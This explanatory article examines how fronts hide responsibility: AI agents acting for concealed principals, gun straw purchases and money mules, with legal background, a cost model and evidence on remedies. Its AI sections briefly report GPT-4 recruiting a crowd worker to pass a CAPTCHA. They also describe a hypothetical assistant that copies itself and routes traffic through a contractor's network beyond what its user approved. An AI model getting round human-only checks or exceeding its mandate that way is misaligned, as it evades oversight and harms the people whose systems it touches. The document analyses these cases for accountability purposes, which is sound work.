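# AI agents and people as fronts: how responsibility is hidden, and which remedies work

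## What is a front, and how does it hide who is responsible?

A front is a person, company or program that acts visibly in place of someone who stays hidden. Suppose a man signs for goods in a shop and carries them out, but another person chose them, supplied the money and is waiting in a car outside. The signature is genuine, but if the goods later turn up somewhere they should not be, the paperwork identifies only the man who signed. People have acted as fronts in roughly this way for gun buyers, holders of criminal money and company owners, and software can now do so too. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through tools such as browsers, accounts and payments. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), they could make purchases, send emails and execute code by late 2025.

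The person in the car is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf another acts. A concealed principal is one whose identity or role is hidden. The shop is a gatekeeper, a business that a front must get past to act. For an AI agent, one such gatekeeper is the vendor, the company that hosts the model the agent calls and keeps the account records. Unlike the front in the shop example, an AI agent also has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. The operator is often also the principal, but a client may pay someone else to run the agent, in which case investigators who find the operator still have to find the principal. Attribution is linking an observed act to the person or account responsible for it.

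The word "agent" had a legal meaning before it was applied to software. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) defines agency as a relationship in which one party, by mutual consent, undertakes to act on behalf of another and subject to that other's control. A broker who sells a house for an absent owner is an agent, but a computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as the go-between. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds the same limit in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of the subject, which requires principal and agent each to be an individual, an organisation, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and obligations. When one person fronts for another, a court can therefore punish both or order both to pay, but when the front is a program, the only person it can hold responsible is the one who is hidden.

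### Hidden identity and hidden intent

The man in the shop hides who gave the order. A front can also hide what that person knew or intended, even when everyone knows who they are. Kleinberger's example is Henry II of England, who exclaimed of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, "Will nobody rid me of this troublesome cleric?" Four barons heard him and killed Becket. The dispute was over what Henry had meant, and he protested that he had never wanted the killing. Under agency law, consent depends on how a reasonable listener would interpret the principal's words and conduct, so the barons acted as Henry's agents whatever he privately thought. But this does not prove what he knew or intended, which a prosecutor may still need to show.

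Rubel, Castro and Pham call this second kind of concealment "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. Suppose a department chair wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it, and when the complaints arrive she points to the committee. On their account, she launders her agency if she is morally responsible for the matter, brings in a person or process that becomes part of the cause, presents that person or process as neutral or reliable, thereby obscures her own part, and as a result fails to account for what happened.

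The last condition matters most. Rubel and colleagues vary the story so that the chair foresees the same vote but delegates because she believes in democratic government of the department. She then owes her colleagues an explanation only for setting up the committee, and she can give an honest one. So delegation is not laundering merely because the result is predictable. Their test is harder to apply to real cases. In 2017, reporters found that Facebook's automated advertising system offered antisemitic audience categories, and an executive said that the company had never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues count that response as laundering, but they expect some readers to disagree. No one doubted that the system was Facebook's, so the disagreement is about how full an explanation the company owed.

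The two kinds of concealment require different evidence. Payment trails and account records can identify the principal, but they are much weaker evidence of intent. To show intent, investigators need the principal's instructions or proof of what the principal could foresee.

### Four arrangements

The oldest arrangement is one person fronting for another, as in the shop example. An AI agent can be the front instead. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the people whom an agent scams, harasses or attacks can observe the harm but cannot identify the vendor account behind it.

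A person can also front for an AI agent. Some checks let only humans through, and an agent that cannot pass one may find someone to lend a name, a body or a signature. Kolt cites an OpenAI test, reported in 2023, in which researchers used the GPT-4 model to recruit a crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The principal in such a case is the person or organisation that set the agent running, and a worker who deals only with the agent may not know who that is.

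Chains combine these. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who taps "yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household's traffic has been running through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the route. No one in the story set out to hide. But Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who makes or uses AI agents knows they risk liability, and so would prefer, other things equal, that the agents' acts be hard to trace. They call the tie between an AI's act and some human principal "thin identity".

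Agency law already covers chains of human agents. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal has signalled consent, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a program in the middle of the chain makes the appointment, no person holds the appointing agent's responsibility.

### Lawful agency and ordinary privacy

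Many honest arrangements hide a principal. A celebrity may buy a house through a broker to avoid photographers. In *Great Expectations*, an example Kleinberger also uses, the lawyer Jaggers hands Pip money from a benefactor he will not name. Pip knows that somebody stands behind Jaggers, and American law calls such a principal unidentified. If the other side does not know that it is dealing with an agent, the principal is undisclosed. The law generally permits this too. According to H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a page from an open legal casebook, an agent who contracts for an undisclosed principal is liable as if a party to the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise. A seller who never learns of the real buyer can therefore still collect from the agent.

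Concealment becomes fronting when it hides who is responsible from someone with a right to know, such as a gatekeeper legally required to ask who the customer is, a court, or a person injured by the act. The contract rule helps little in these cases because it makes the agent liable for the price but does nothing about a buyer whom the seller should have turned away.

We can distinguish privacy from fronting in much the same way. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national identity system that ties an AI agent to a verified person without revealing that person to any business. The State Information Center, a state body, holds the link between the agent and a pseudonymous reference, and the Ministry of Public Security can match that reference to a name. A court can still have the user identified, but the legal authority seeking the name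 must compel first the Center and then the Ministry.

Some of the paper's authors work for bodies that run the system, so their list of its weaknesses carries more weight. A state that compels both agencies faces no technical barrier. Tracing can also end at what they call a straw principal, a real person whom someone else recruits, pays or coerces to pass the identity check. Because the check happens once per person, the recruit can then register any number of agents. A lawful trace that correctly follows the system's rules will lead to the recruit. The authors describe the principal on record as definite but possibly not responsible. Fronting can therefore occur even when a name is verified, and people may withhold their names for ordinary privacy reasons.

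### When a front pays

A front costs money and adds a potential witness, so a principal will want one only under some conditions. The model below is this reference's own illustration of them. Let

- *p* be the chance that the authorities detect the act;
- *q* the chance that investigators then get from the front to the principal;
- *S* the principal's penalty;
- *F* the front's penalty;
- *w* the fee that the principal pays the front.

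We assume that both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they weigh a penalty only by its size times its probability, and that detection always exposes the front.

A principal who acts in person expects to lose *pS*. With a front in place the penalty arrives only if detection and tracing both succeed, so the expected loss falls to *pqS*. The saving is *p*(1 − *q*)*S*, and the principal gains from the front when *w* is below that figure. The front expects to lose *pF* and accepts when *w* is above it. A fee that suits both exists only if *pF* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)*S*, and dividing by *p* gives

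*F* < (1 − *q*)*S*.

The chance of detection, *p*, cancels out of the inequality. Better detection raises the front's fee and the front's value to the principal in the same proportion, so it gives the principal no reason to prefer acting in person. It does still deter the act itself. At the lowest fee a front would take, the principal's expected cost is *p*(*qS* + *F*) with a front and *pS* without one, and both rise with *p*. Fronts do damage because, whenever the inequality holds, *qS* + *F* is smaller than *S*, and some acts that were too risky to do in person become worth doing.

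Some companies seem to have explicitly made taking the punishment for the company part of an executive's job. According to Lexchin, the researcher John Braithwaite reported in a 1984 book on the drug industry that he had interviewed two American executives with the job title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". If a court convicted the company and imposed a prison sentence, they would serve it, and they were presumably paid more for taking that risk.

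*Agent's liability versus principal's liability when attitudes toward risk differ* (Privileggi, Marchese and Cassone, 2001) models a similar bargain under less simple assumptions. A principal pays an agent to carry out an illegal act and conceal it, and the agent's effort lowers the chance of detection, *p*. The agent is risk-averse and so wants more than the average loss as compensation. Moving a given sanction from the principal to the agent therefore always reduces the principal's net gain. The drawback is that an agent who faces the sanction may work harder at concealment, which lowers *p*.

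*q* and *F* are also linked. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) models a firm that induces an employee to commit a crime for the firm's benefit. Prosecutors can offer the employee a lower penalty in return for cooperation, which raises the chance of convicting the firm. But an employee who expects leniency will commit the crime for less money, so the higher chance of conviction has to outweigh what the firm saves on paying the employee. The offer is also worthless to an employee whose fine the firm will reimburse in full. The simple model also leaves out access. A principal whom a gatekeeper would refuse needs the front to get the goods at all, and may pay far more than *p*(1 − *q*)*S*.

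If the front is duped into believing the job is honest, they do not take *F* into account, whatever the law says, and will accept any fee that covers their trouble. The only remaining condition is the principal's: *w* must be below *p*(1 − *q*)*S*. A heavier sentence for fronts has no effect until the person learns that it applies to them.

With software, *F* is zero and *w* is the running cost. Kolt explains that rewards and penalties work through self-interest, which a program need not have. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever people program them to maximise. Arbel and colleagues disagree in part. They argue that capable AI agents pursue goals and need money and computing power to do so. They therefore propose legislation that would make the agents act through a new type of company, which would own those resources and could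 lose them. This would bring back something like *F*, and it would also raise *q* because each company would need an identifiable human owner.

The same calculation applies to chains of fronts. Suppose a second front stands between the first and the principal, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that investigators who reach each front trace past it. The overall chance of reaching the principal is then *q*₁*q*₂. Investigators expose the second front only if they get past the first, so it charges only *pq*₁*F*₂, where *F*₂ is its own penalty, and hiring it makes sense when *F*₂ < (1 − *q*₂)*S*. Each additional human front must meet the same condition. A software front meets it automatically, so the principal need only compare its running cost with the extra protection it provides.

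### Machine-speed delegation

That running cost can be very low. Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting another instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. Machine-speed delegation means handing tasks to software that acts many times faster than people can review. Software that acts without review is not new. Kleinberger quotes a model American statute on computer contracts that already defined an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual" at the time. But one instruction can now set off more acts, of more kinds, and Kolt expects monitoring to become costly for agents that work at "superhuman speed and scale".

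The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned in 1960 that a machine may act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. Wiener was worried about machines with the wrong purpose, but with fronts the problem arises even if the machine does exactly what its principal wants. A shop assistant who has doubts about a customer can hold up the sale and question him, whereas a gatekeeper that receives requests faster than its staff can read them has to leave that judgement to a fixed rule or another program.

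## How do straw purchases of guns work, and what has reduced them?

In a straw purchase, the buyer of a gun hides that it is for someone else. In May 2009 Julius Burton, who was 18 and too young to buy a handgun from a dealer, asked a 21-year-old friend to get him one. The Trace (2015), a news site that covers guns, reported that the two went together to Badger Guns, a shop on the western edge of Milwaukee, Wisconsin. The friend filled in the paperwork and paid, then gave the gun to Burton for $60. A month later Burton shot two police officers in the head during a traffic stop.

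The friend was the front, Burton was the principal, and the shop was the gatekeeper. Federal law requires licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to run a background check on the buyer. The buyer also fills in a federal form, Form 4473, and certifies that he is the actual buyer. Keane (2026), in *Prosecutors Endanger Communities by Going Soft*, an article for the gun industry's trade association, says the crime is committed when someone who may lawfully own a gun declares on the form that it is for his own use but means to pass it on. The background check can be accurate and still miss the person who will end up with the gun, because it covers only the buyer. The buyer then hands over the gun somewhere else, usually with no record.

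If police later recover the gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that oversees dealers, to trace it. ATF uses the serial number to follow the gun from the manufacturer to the dealer, whose copy of the form names the buyer. The trace usually ends with that buyer because, as ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000), a study of 1,530 trafficking investigations, explains, unlicensed sellers need not keep records and there is no effective way to track a gun beyond its first retail sale. A trace can therefore lead police from a principal caught with the gun to the front who bought it. But if police found only the gun, the trace doesn't identify the principal, and the front can say that he lost the gun or sold it to a stranger.

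### Time-to-crime

Investigators can rarely see a straw buyer hand over the gun, so they look at time-to-crime, the interval between a gun's retail sale and its recovery by police. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) describes an interval under three years as a possible sign of illegal activity by dealers or traffickers, and one under a year as a very strong sign. The reasoning is that people who buy a gun for themselves seldom part with it within months.

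A short interval between a gun's sale and its recovery can have causes other than a straw purchase. A thief may take a new gun, or the buyer may commit the crime himself. Short intervals also become more common when people buy more guns. In California, the share of handguns recovered in violent crimes within a year of sale rose from 7% in 2010 to 33% in 2021, but yearly handgun purchases more than doubled over the same period, and Laqueur and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise. The interval also depends on which sale it is counted from. ATF counts from the first retail sale, and by that method the median in California was 14.9 years. Using the later legal sales that California also records, it was 12.8 years.

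### Who the buyers are

ATF asked its agents to fill in a survey on each of 9,708 closed trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021. According to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, the agents identified at least one trafficking channel in 8,373 of them. Of those cases, 3,305 (39.5%) involved a straw buyer or a ring of straw buyers, and 40.7% involved unlicensed dealing by private sellers. A case could count under both. Straw cases involved an average of 11.4 guns, against 20.1 for unlicensed dealing. But guns turned up in shootings in 24% of the straw cases for which agents had an answer, against 16% for unlicensed dealers.

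Most of the traffickers whom agents identified were men (84%). Of the 1,841 women, 72% were straw purchasers. ATF gives no such breakdown for the men, so these figures don't show whether most straw buyers are women. About 37% of all traffickers had no known criminal activity. Among the people who ended up with the guns and whose background agents knew, 60% had felony convictions. Convicted felons use straw buyers because the buyers can pass the background check.

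ATF chose to open these cases, so they reflect what investigators noticed and had time to pursue. They are poor evidence of how many guns reach criminals by each route.

### Punishing the buyer

For decades federal law had no specific offence of straw purchasing, so prosecutors charged buyers with lying to the dealer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this charge applies even when the intended owner could lawfully have bought the gun himself. Bruce Abramski had bought a pistol for his uncle, who had sent him a cheque for it, and stated on the purchase form that he was the actual buyer. He argued that the lie made no difference because both men could lawfully own guns. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned for the majority that background checks and sales records are useful only if they concern the person who is really getting the gun. Justice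 Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that Congress had regulated the sale to the person at the counter and had not forbidden anyone to buy for another lawful owner.

Congress created a specific offence for straw purchases in the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of June 2022. *Two Years of the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act*, an update from the gun-control group Giffords, explains that section 932 of the federal criminal code now prohibits buying a gun for someone who cannot legally have it or who intends to commit a crime with it. Section 933 covers trafficking, including transfers to people who would commit a felony by possessing the gun. Abramski's uncle could lawfully own a pistol and planned no crime with it, so prosecutors would still have to charge a purchase like Abramski's as a false statement.

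Prosecutors took up the new offences slowly. NCJA's *Feds Charge 250 People Under New Law on Gun Trafficking*, a summary of a Washington Post report, says that 207 defendants were prosecuted in the first 16 months, 80 of them under the straw-purchase provision. That is only about 60 straw-purchase defendants a year, whereas ATF agents had been opening about 660 straw-purchase investigations a year before the Act. The Justice Department later announced that more than 500 defendants had been charged under the Act's new criminal provisions. In June 2026, a press release from Senator Gillibrand's office credited her trafficking measure with imprisoning hundreds of gun traffickers.

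A recent monthly count suggests much the same pace. TRAC's *Weapons Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026), from a research group that obtains federal case records, lists five prosecutions that month with straw purchasing as the lead charge and 18 with trafficking. Another 531 had a lead charge under section 922, which covers both false statements to dealers and possession by felons, so some of these will be cases against straw buyers. TRAC's *Weapons Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026) records 663 weapons prosecutions of all kinds that month, 26.2% fewer than five years earlier. Keane complains that prosecutors go easy on repeat straw buyers. His association represents an industry that would rather have buyers prosecuted than dealers, but the counts give his complaint some support.

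ATF often warns buyers instead of referring them for prosecution. According to ATF's *Summary and Conclusions* to the original version of its 2017–2021 study, agents used some form of interdiction or deterrence in a quarter of cases. The most common form was an interview with a verbal warning, and warning letters about straw purchasing were also among the five most common. Agents closed 65% of these cases without referring anyone for prosecution, and ATF concludes that the methods are effective. But closing a case shows only that agents stopped pursuing it, and ATF did not compare the buyers it warned with similar buyers it left alone. A warning may well deter a buyer who did not know the penalty, but these figures cannot show how often that happens.

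### Stings and lawsuits against dealers

The evidence on dealers is much better, largely because of the work of Daniel Webster, a public-health researcher at Johns Hopkins University. Webster (2003) notes that about 1% of licensed dealers sell most of the guns that police recover in crimes. In November 1998, Chicago police ran undercover stings that caught many of the dozen dealers who sold the most such guns making blatantly illegal sales. ATF then investigated, and prosecutors took several of the dealers to court.

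Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, studied what happened after dealers in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, faced stings and lawsuits. They counted new crime guns, meaning guns that police recovered within a year of sale, and used an interrupted time series to look for a break in the trend when the stings took place. They also followed comparison cities, in case something else was reducing crime guns everywhere. In Chicago the flow of new crime guns fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). Detroit had a gradual fall, which is harder to attribute to a sudden event. Gary had no significant change, and neither did the comparison cities around the time of the stings.

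Similar stings had a large effect in one city, a possible effect in another and no detectable effect in a third. The stings were also accompanied by publicity and lawsuits, and the study design cannot separate the effects of the three.

New York City later tried a more elaborate version on dealers in other states. *Expert Report* (Webster, 2025) describes how the city picked dealers whose names had come up in trafficking investigations and sent undercover buyers to attempt obvious straw purchases. Twenty-four dealers who made the sales settled with the city and agreed to follow practices for preventing straw sales and theft, under a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained electronic sales records from ten of the 24 and matched them with guns that New York police had recovered. The probability that New York police would recover a gun sold by these shops fell by 82%.

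This figure adjusts for the number of guns each shop sold, so a drop in business alone cannot explain it. But it covers fewer than half of the dealers who settled, and it cannot show whether traffickers switched to other shops. Webster also wrote the report as a paid expert for Philadelphia, which is suing two gun shops, and he is describing his own earlier research.

### The shop that changed what it sold

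Milwaukee was a test of what a single dealer can do. Between 1996 and 1999, according to Webster, one shop sold most of the guns that police there recovered in crimes. In May 1999 the press reported that ATF had traced more crime guns to it than to any other dealer in the country. Within days, the owners said they would stop selling the cheap handguns that criminals favoured at the time.

Webster counted guns that the shop had sold and that police recovered within a year from someone other than the buyer. This excludes buyers who used their own guns in crimes, which makes the count a better proxy for straw purchases. The count fell by 66%. It also fell by 48% for guns other than cheap handguns, which a smaller choice of cheap handguns would not explain, so Webster infers that the staff had also become more careful about whom they sold to. The flow of new guns to criminals across the city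 fell by an estimated 44%, so most of the buyers the shop lost cannot simply have gone to its competitors.

The improvement did not last. In 2003 Congress attached a rider to a spending law that restricted ATF's release of trace data, so the press could no longer easily report which shops sold the most crime guns. Soon afterwards the shop's count rose by 203%, or by 78% with the cheap handguns excluded. The combined count for other dealers had no such swings. This is only one shop, and newspapers, ATF and local police had all been watching it. Still, its sales practices seem to have improved when the public could see the results, then worsened after the data was restricted.

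### Inspections and purchase limits

States can inspect gun dealers routinely, while publicity depends on a newspaper taking an interest. *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower*, a page by the gun-control group Everytown, takes its figure from a 2009 study by Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli. They compared 54 cities and found less in-state trafficking where dealers faced strong regulation and oversight. The study compared the cities at one time, not before and after a policy change. States that regulate dealers closely also differ in other ways, so the 64% figure is an association and may overstate what inspections would achieve elsewhere.

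Federal inspections are infrequent. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that ATF audits between 12% and 40% of dealers in a given five-year period, and adds that most dealers who break the rules keep their licences. Mild penalties may change little, as the case of Delia's, one of the shops in the Philadelphia case, suggests. In 2016 ATF inspectors found that the shop had knowingly made a straw sale, and the agency fined it and temporarily suspended its licence. Webster, who is giving evidence against the shop, found no substantial change afterwards in how it screened buyers or trained its staff. In 2020 police in Pennsylvania recovered 130 guns within a year of their sale by Delia's, more than for any other dealer in the state.

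Another approach limits how many guns each person can buy in a given period. In 1993 Virginia restricted buyers to one handgun a month. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* (Takada, Choi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research which found that crime guns recovered in the Northeast then became less likely to come from Virginia, relative to other southeastern states. However, the 54-city comparison found no effect of such limits on trafficking within a state.

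Both findings can be right, because a monthly limit hurts a trafficker who needs many handguns to make the drive north worthwhile but doesn't stop a woman from buying one pistol for her boyfriend. In ATF's investigations, 57% of the cases with a known number of guns involved five or fewer. Traffickers can also move to another state. Takada and colleagues mapped the flow of crime guns between states from 2010 to 2017 and found that, for each standard deviation increase in the number of gun laws, a state supplied guns to 42% fewer other states and received them from 73% more.

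### What a dealer could notice

All of the remedies aimed at dealers are based on the assumption that dealers can recognise a straw purchase and that some choose not to. Laqueur and colleagues cite surveys and interviews in which some licensed dealers were willing to supply criminals. Webster describes a small survey in Baltimore of people on parole or probation who had used the underground gun market. Nearly a third knew of shops where certain employees would sell off the books or allow an obvious straw purchase.

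In the Philadelphia case, a former ATF agent reviewed sales to buyers whom prosecutors later charged. He flagged eight customers at Delia's and three at the other shop, Tanner's, who together had bought 78 guns. The warning signs included purchases of several handguns at once, near-duplicate models, cash payment, errors on the form and odd behaviour by the buyer or a companion. The city had hired him, and he knew the buyers had been charged, which makes warning signs easier to see.

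*Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* (Robinson, McCort and colleagues, 2024) used California's sales records to follow about 4.3 million handguns sold between 1996 and 2021, including those never linked to a crime. It estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly guns in different groups turn up in crimes when other characteristics are equal. The hazard was 37% higher if the buyer was a woman, 34% higher for a first handgun and 71% higher for a cheap make. Compared with buyers who had bought no handguns in the previous year, those who had bought more than twelve had a 60% higher hazard. Those who had bought two to five, which is more typical of a collector than of a straw buyer, had a 27% lower hazard.

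Those ratios would not help a dealer much in judging a buyer. Only 0.8% of the handguns were recovered by police in crimes, so even if a buyer had twice the average risk, there would be a more than 98% chance that the gun would not be recovered in a crime. Some of the differences, especially those by race, may partly reflect where and whom police search. The records also do not identify who had the gun when police recovered it, so they do not distinguish a straw buyer from a buyer who committed the crime himself.

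A dealer's own history is more useful for deciding which shops to inspect. For each additional percentage point of a shop's sales that became crime guns within the calendar year, the guns it sold the next year had a 22% higher hazard of becoming crime guns. Each additional percentage point of refused sales was associated with a 4% higher hazard. Raw totals of crime guns can mislead, however, because they partly reflect how many guns a shop sells. Laqueur and colleagues found that 10% of California's dealers accounted for 95% of its crime guns, but after they adjusted for sales volume, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25%.

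### Do the traces describe the real market?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from guns that police happened to recover and trace. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, another study of California's records, notes that police never recover many of the guns used in crimes, and that illegal transfers after the last legal sale leave no record. Gang members and other offenders also rarely buy from shops. In a 2016 national survey of prisoners, which Laqueur and colleagues cite, only 7% of those who had a gun during their offence had bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name, while 43% had got it on the illicit market. Robinson and colleagues note that research in Boston found longer times-to-crime for guns recovered from high-risk people. Many of those guns had probably passed through several hands.

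Webster replies that prisoners can name only the last person in the chain. In the same survey 10.8% said that somebody else had bought the gun for them, and guns from the illicit market may also have begun as straw purchases. In the Boston and New York studies that Robinson and colleagues review, the person with the gun was not its original buyer in more than 90% of cases. But theft would produce the same pattern. *Whose guns are stolen?* gives estimates of 200,000 to 500,000 guns stolen in the United States each year and suggests that theft is often how guns first enter the illegal market, even if few offenders steal their own. In California about 8% of recovered crime guns had an earlier theft report, though some owners never report a theft. Webster concedes that there is almost no data on how the underground market gets its guns.

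If the guns police recover are not representative of all crime guns, they cannot show precisely what share straw buyers supply. The findings on stings are less affected, because a consistent bias would be present both before and after the sting and would largely cancel out of the comparison. The comparison would mislead only if Chicago's police had changed how they searched for or traced guns at the same time. Such a change is conceivable during a crackdown, and comparison cities could not reveal it. A fall in new crime guns also does not mean an equal fall in shootings, because offenders can use older guns for longer.

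### The dealer or the buyer?

No study has directly compared targeting dealers with targeting buyers. Before-and-after measurements of dealers, mostly from one research group, show large falls in Chicago, in Milwaukee and among the shops that settled with New York. The evidence on buyers consists of counts of charges and warnings, with no estimate of how many purchases these prevented. On present evidence, a city that wants fewer straw purchases should start with its dealers. This would also work better in practice because a trafficker can replace a lost buyer with anyone who has a clean record, while a shop that becomes careful turns away every suspicious buyer.

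The advantage is greatest where a few bad shops dominate, and there may now be fewer such shops. In 2010, a quarter of California's dealers accounted for half of the crime guns recovered within a year of sale, but by 2019 a quarter accounted for only 35%. Nationally, corrupt dealers appeared in almost 9% of the trafficking cases in ATF's 2000 study and in less than 2% of those from 2017 to 2021. ATF lists better screening and prosecutions among the possible reasons. A buyer who comes alone, asks for one gun and has an ordinary story can still fool an honest dealer. In that sale only the buyer knows about the principal, so preventing it depends on the threat of prosecution.

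Dealers can also use traces to catch buyers who come back. When a shop receives a trace request, it learns that police have recovered a gun it sold, and it can look up the buyer in its own records. Webster recommends that Delia's keep these requests for up to five years, along with the name of the employee who made each sale. Neither Philadelphia shop kept a do-not-sell list, and the manager of Tanner's testified that the shop had no process for telling sales staff that police had traced a customer's earlier gun.

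## How do money mules work, and what has reduced them?

A money mule is a person whose bank account criminals use to pass on money, with or without the person's knowledge. The mule fronts for a thief much as a straw buyer fronts for someone who cannot buy a gun. The bank's records identify the mule as the account's owner but do not identify the thief.

Much of the money that mules move in Britain comes from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending a payment themselves, perhaps by posing as a seller or their bank. A recruiter finds an account holder who will either forward money on instruction or hand over the card and login. The criminal gives the victim the account's details, and the victim pays. Whoever controls the account then splits the money and sends it on until someone can withdraw it as cash, move it abroad or convert it into cryptocurrency.

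Money can leave a mule's account very fast. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for a British security think tank, analysed £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in summer 2024. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and a further 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day.

Most of the money (57%) went out through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, in 7,631 payments averaging £532. Such payments may go to second-generation mules, who receive money from other mules rather than from victims. Another 18% went on card payments, and 10% came out as cash. Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so some of the mules were probably just spending the money. But the biggest recipient of card payments by value was a company that sends money abroad, and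 the third biggest was a cryptocurrency exchange.

Lloyds paid for the study, which covers only accounts that the bank had identified as mules. Mules who move money slowly may be harder to spot, so the typical mule could be slower than those in the study.

### Duped, suspicious and complicit mules

*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British Home Office, uses an FBI classification that sorts mules into three groups. Unwitting mules do not know that they are doing anything illegal. Witting mules suspect it, or ignore obvious warning signs, and carry on. Complicit mules know that the money comes from crime. People can move between these groups, for example when someone who took what looked like an office job starts to wonder why the work is forwarding money.

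Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 99 people who had moved money in this way, 251 times in total. The request came by email in 29% of cases, through posts, advertisements or direct messages on social media or elsewhere online in 26%, by text or messaging app in 24%, and by word of mouth in 18%. In 80% of cases the mule knew the person asking, online or offline, and many mules saw it as a favour. The survey included only people who had said they would be willing to move money in a hypothetical scenario, so these percentages may not hold for mules in general. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules in depth, but all nine were unwitting, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who knew what they were doing.

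Bekkers and Leukfeldt examined 43 Dutch Instagram accounts that were probably recruiting mules. Most of the recruiters posted pictures of cash and expensive accessories and waited for people to get in touch.

Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, showed Instagram users aged 18 to 25 mock advertisements offering money for the use of a bank card. One promised a few thousand euros soon, another said that others had already done it, and another claimed that it was completely legal. Up to 3% of users clicked, most often on the promise of riches or the claim of legality. Those who clicked reached a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign.

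A click shows curiosity more than willingness to hand over a card. *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, by Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues, reports a separate survey in which under 1% of young Dutch respondents admitted to having been a mule, though some mules will have kept quiet. Recruiters also approach young people in person, in schoolyards and at metro stations, according to VU Amsterdam's account of Bekkers's doctoral research.

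Many people do not realise that lending out a bank account can be a crime. In a poll of 2,233 British adults reported by Jeffreson and colleagues, only 37% said it was illegal for a woman to give an organisation access to her account in return for £5,000 and commission. The poll described three such arrangements, and 12% of those aged 16 to 24 recognised all three as illegal, compared with 27% of those aged 55 to 75.

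*Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* examined 112 statements by mules in Dutch investigations into phishing and malware. Some mules said they had not known they were committing an offence, while others blamed the victims for poor security. Suspects have good reason to claim ignorance, so these statements probably overstate how many mules were duped.

### Are mules the scarce input?

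*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why a thief who has someone's bank password still needs a mule. American rules require banks to refund consumers for electronic transfers they did not authorise. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, any customer could send her savings to a secret account of her own, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks cannot allow that, so they must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password, and a thief cannot keep money taken that way.

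A mule solves this problem by accepting a reversible transfer and then sending the money on through an irreversible one. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union. The mule has to sign for the wire, so he cannot later disown it. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has then lost the $8,100 he wired to the thief. If the mule cannot pay, a bank bears the loss.

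Stealing small amounts that the victim might overlook does not avoid the problem. To take $10,000 in transfers of $10, a thief must make 1,000 of them. If each transfer has a chance *p* of being detected, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which exceeds one half only if *p* is below 0.07%.

Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves had more stolen passwords than they could turn into cash. Researchers who observed one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen banking passwords, equivalent to about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer. Emptying all of those accounts would take roughly one mule per password, and Florêncio and Herley found it hard to imagine anyone recruiting so many. Sellers also offered logins for 5% or less of the account balance, which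 makes little sense if the account is easy to empty.

The 2011 paper names both mule recruitment and the banks' own fraud detection as possible bottlenecks. Florêncio and Herley's earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, concluded more firmly that recruitment "appears the true bottleneck in online fraud". *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, by the blogger jabenninghoff (2012), reports that Krebs objected to another part of the argument, pointing out that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses. Florêncio and Herley had limited their claims to American consumers. Krebs's objection is a good one about who loses money, but it does not show that mules were easy to find.

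Later evidence supports part of the argument. In push payment fraud the victim sends the money, so the criminal needs no password but still needs an account to receive it. But mules no longer look so scarce. Insurance Edge's *Shall We Delve Deeper into The Instagram `Quick Money’ Scams?* (2025) reports that 37 of Britain's largest banks and payment companies closed 226,957 mule accounts in one year. That is about three-quarters of the number Florêncio and Herley found hard to imagine, and it covers only one country.

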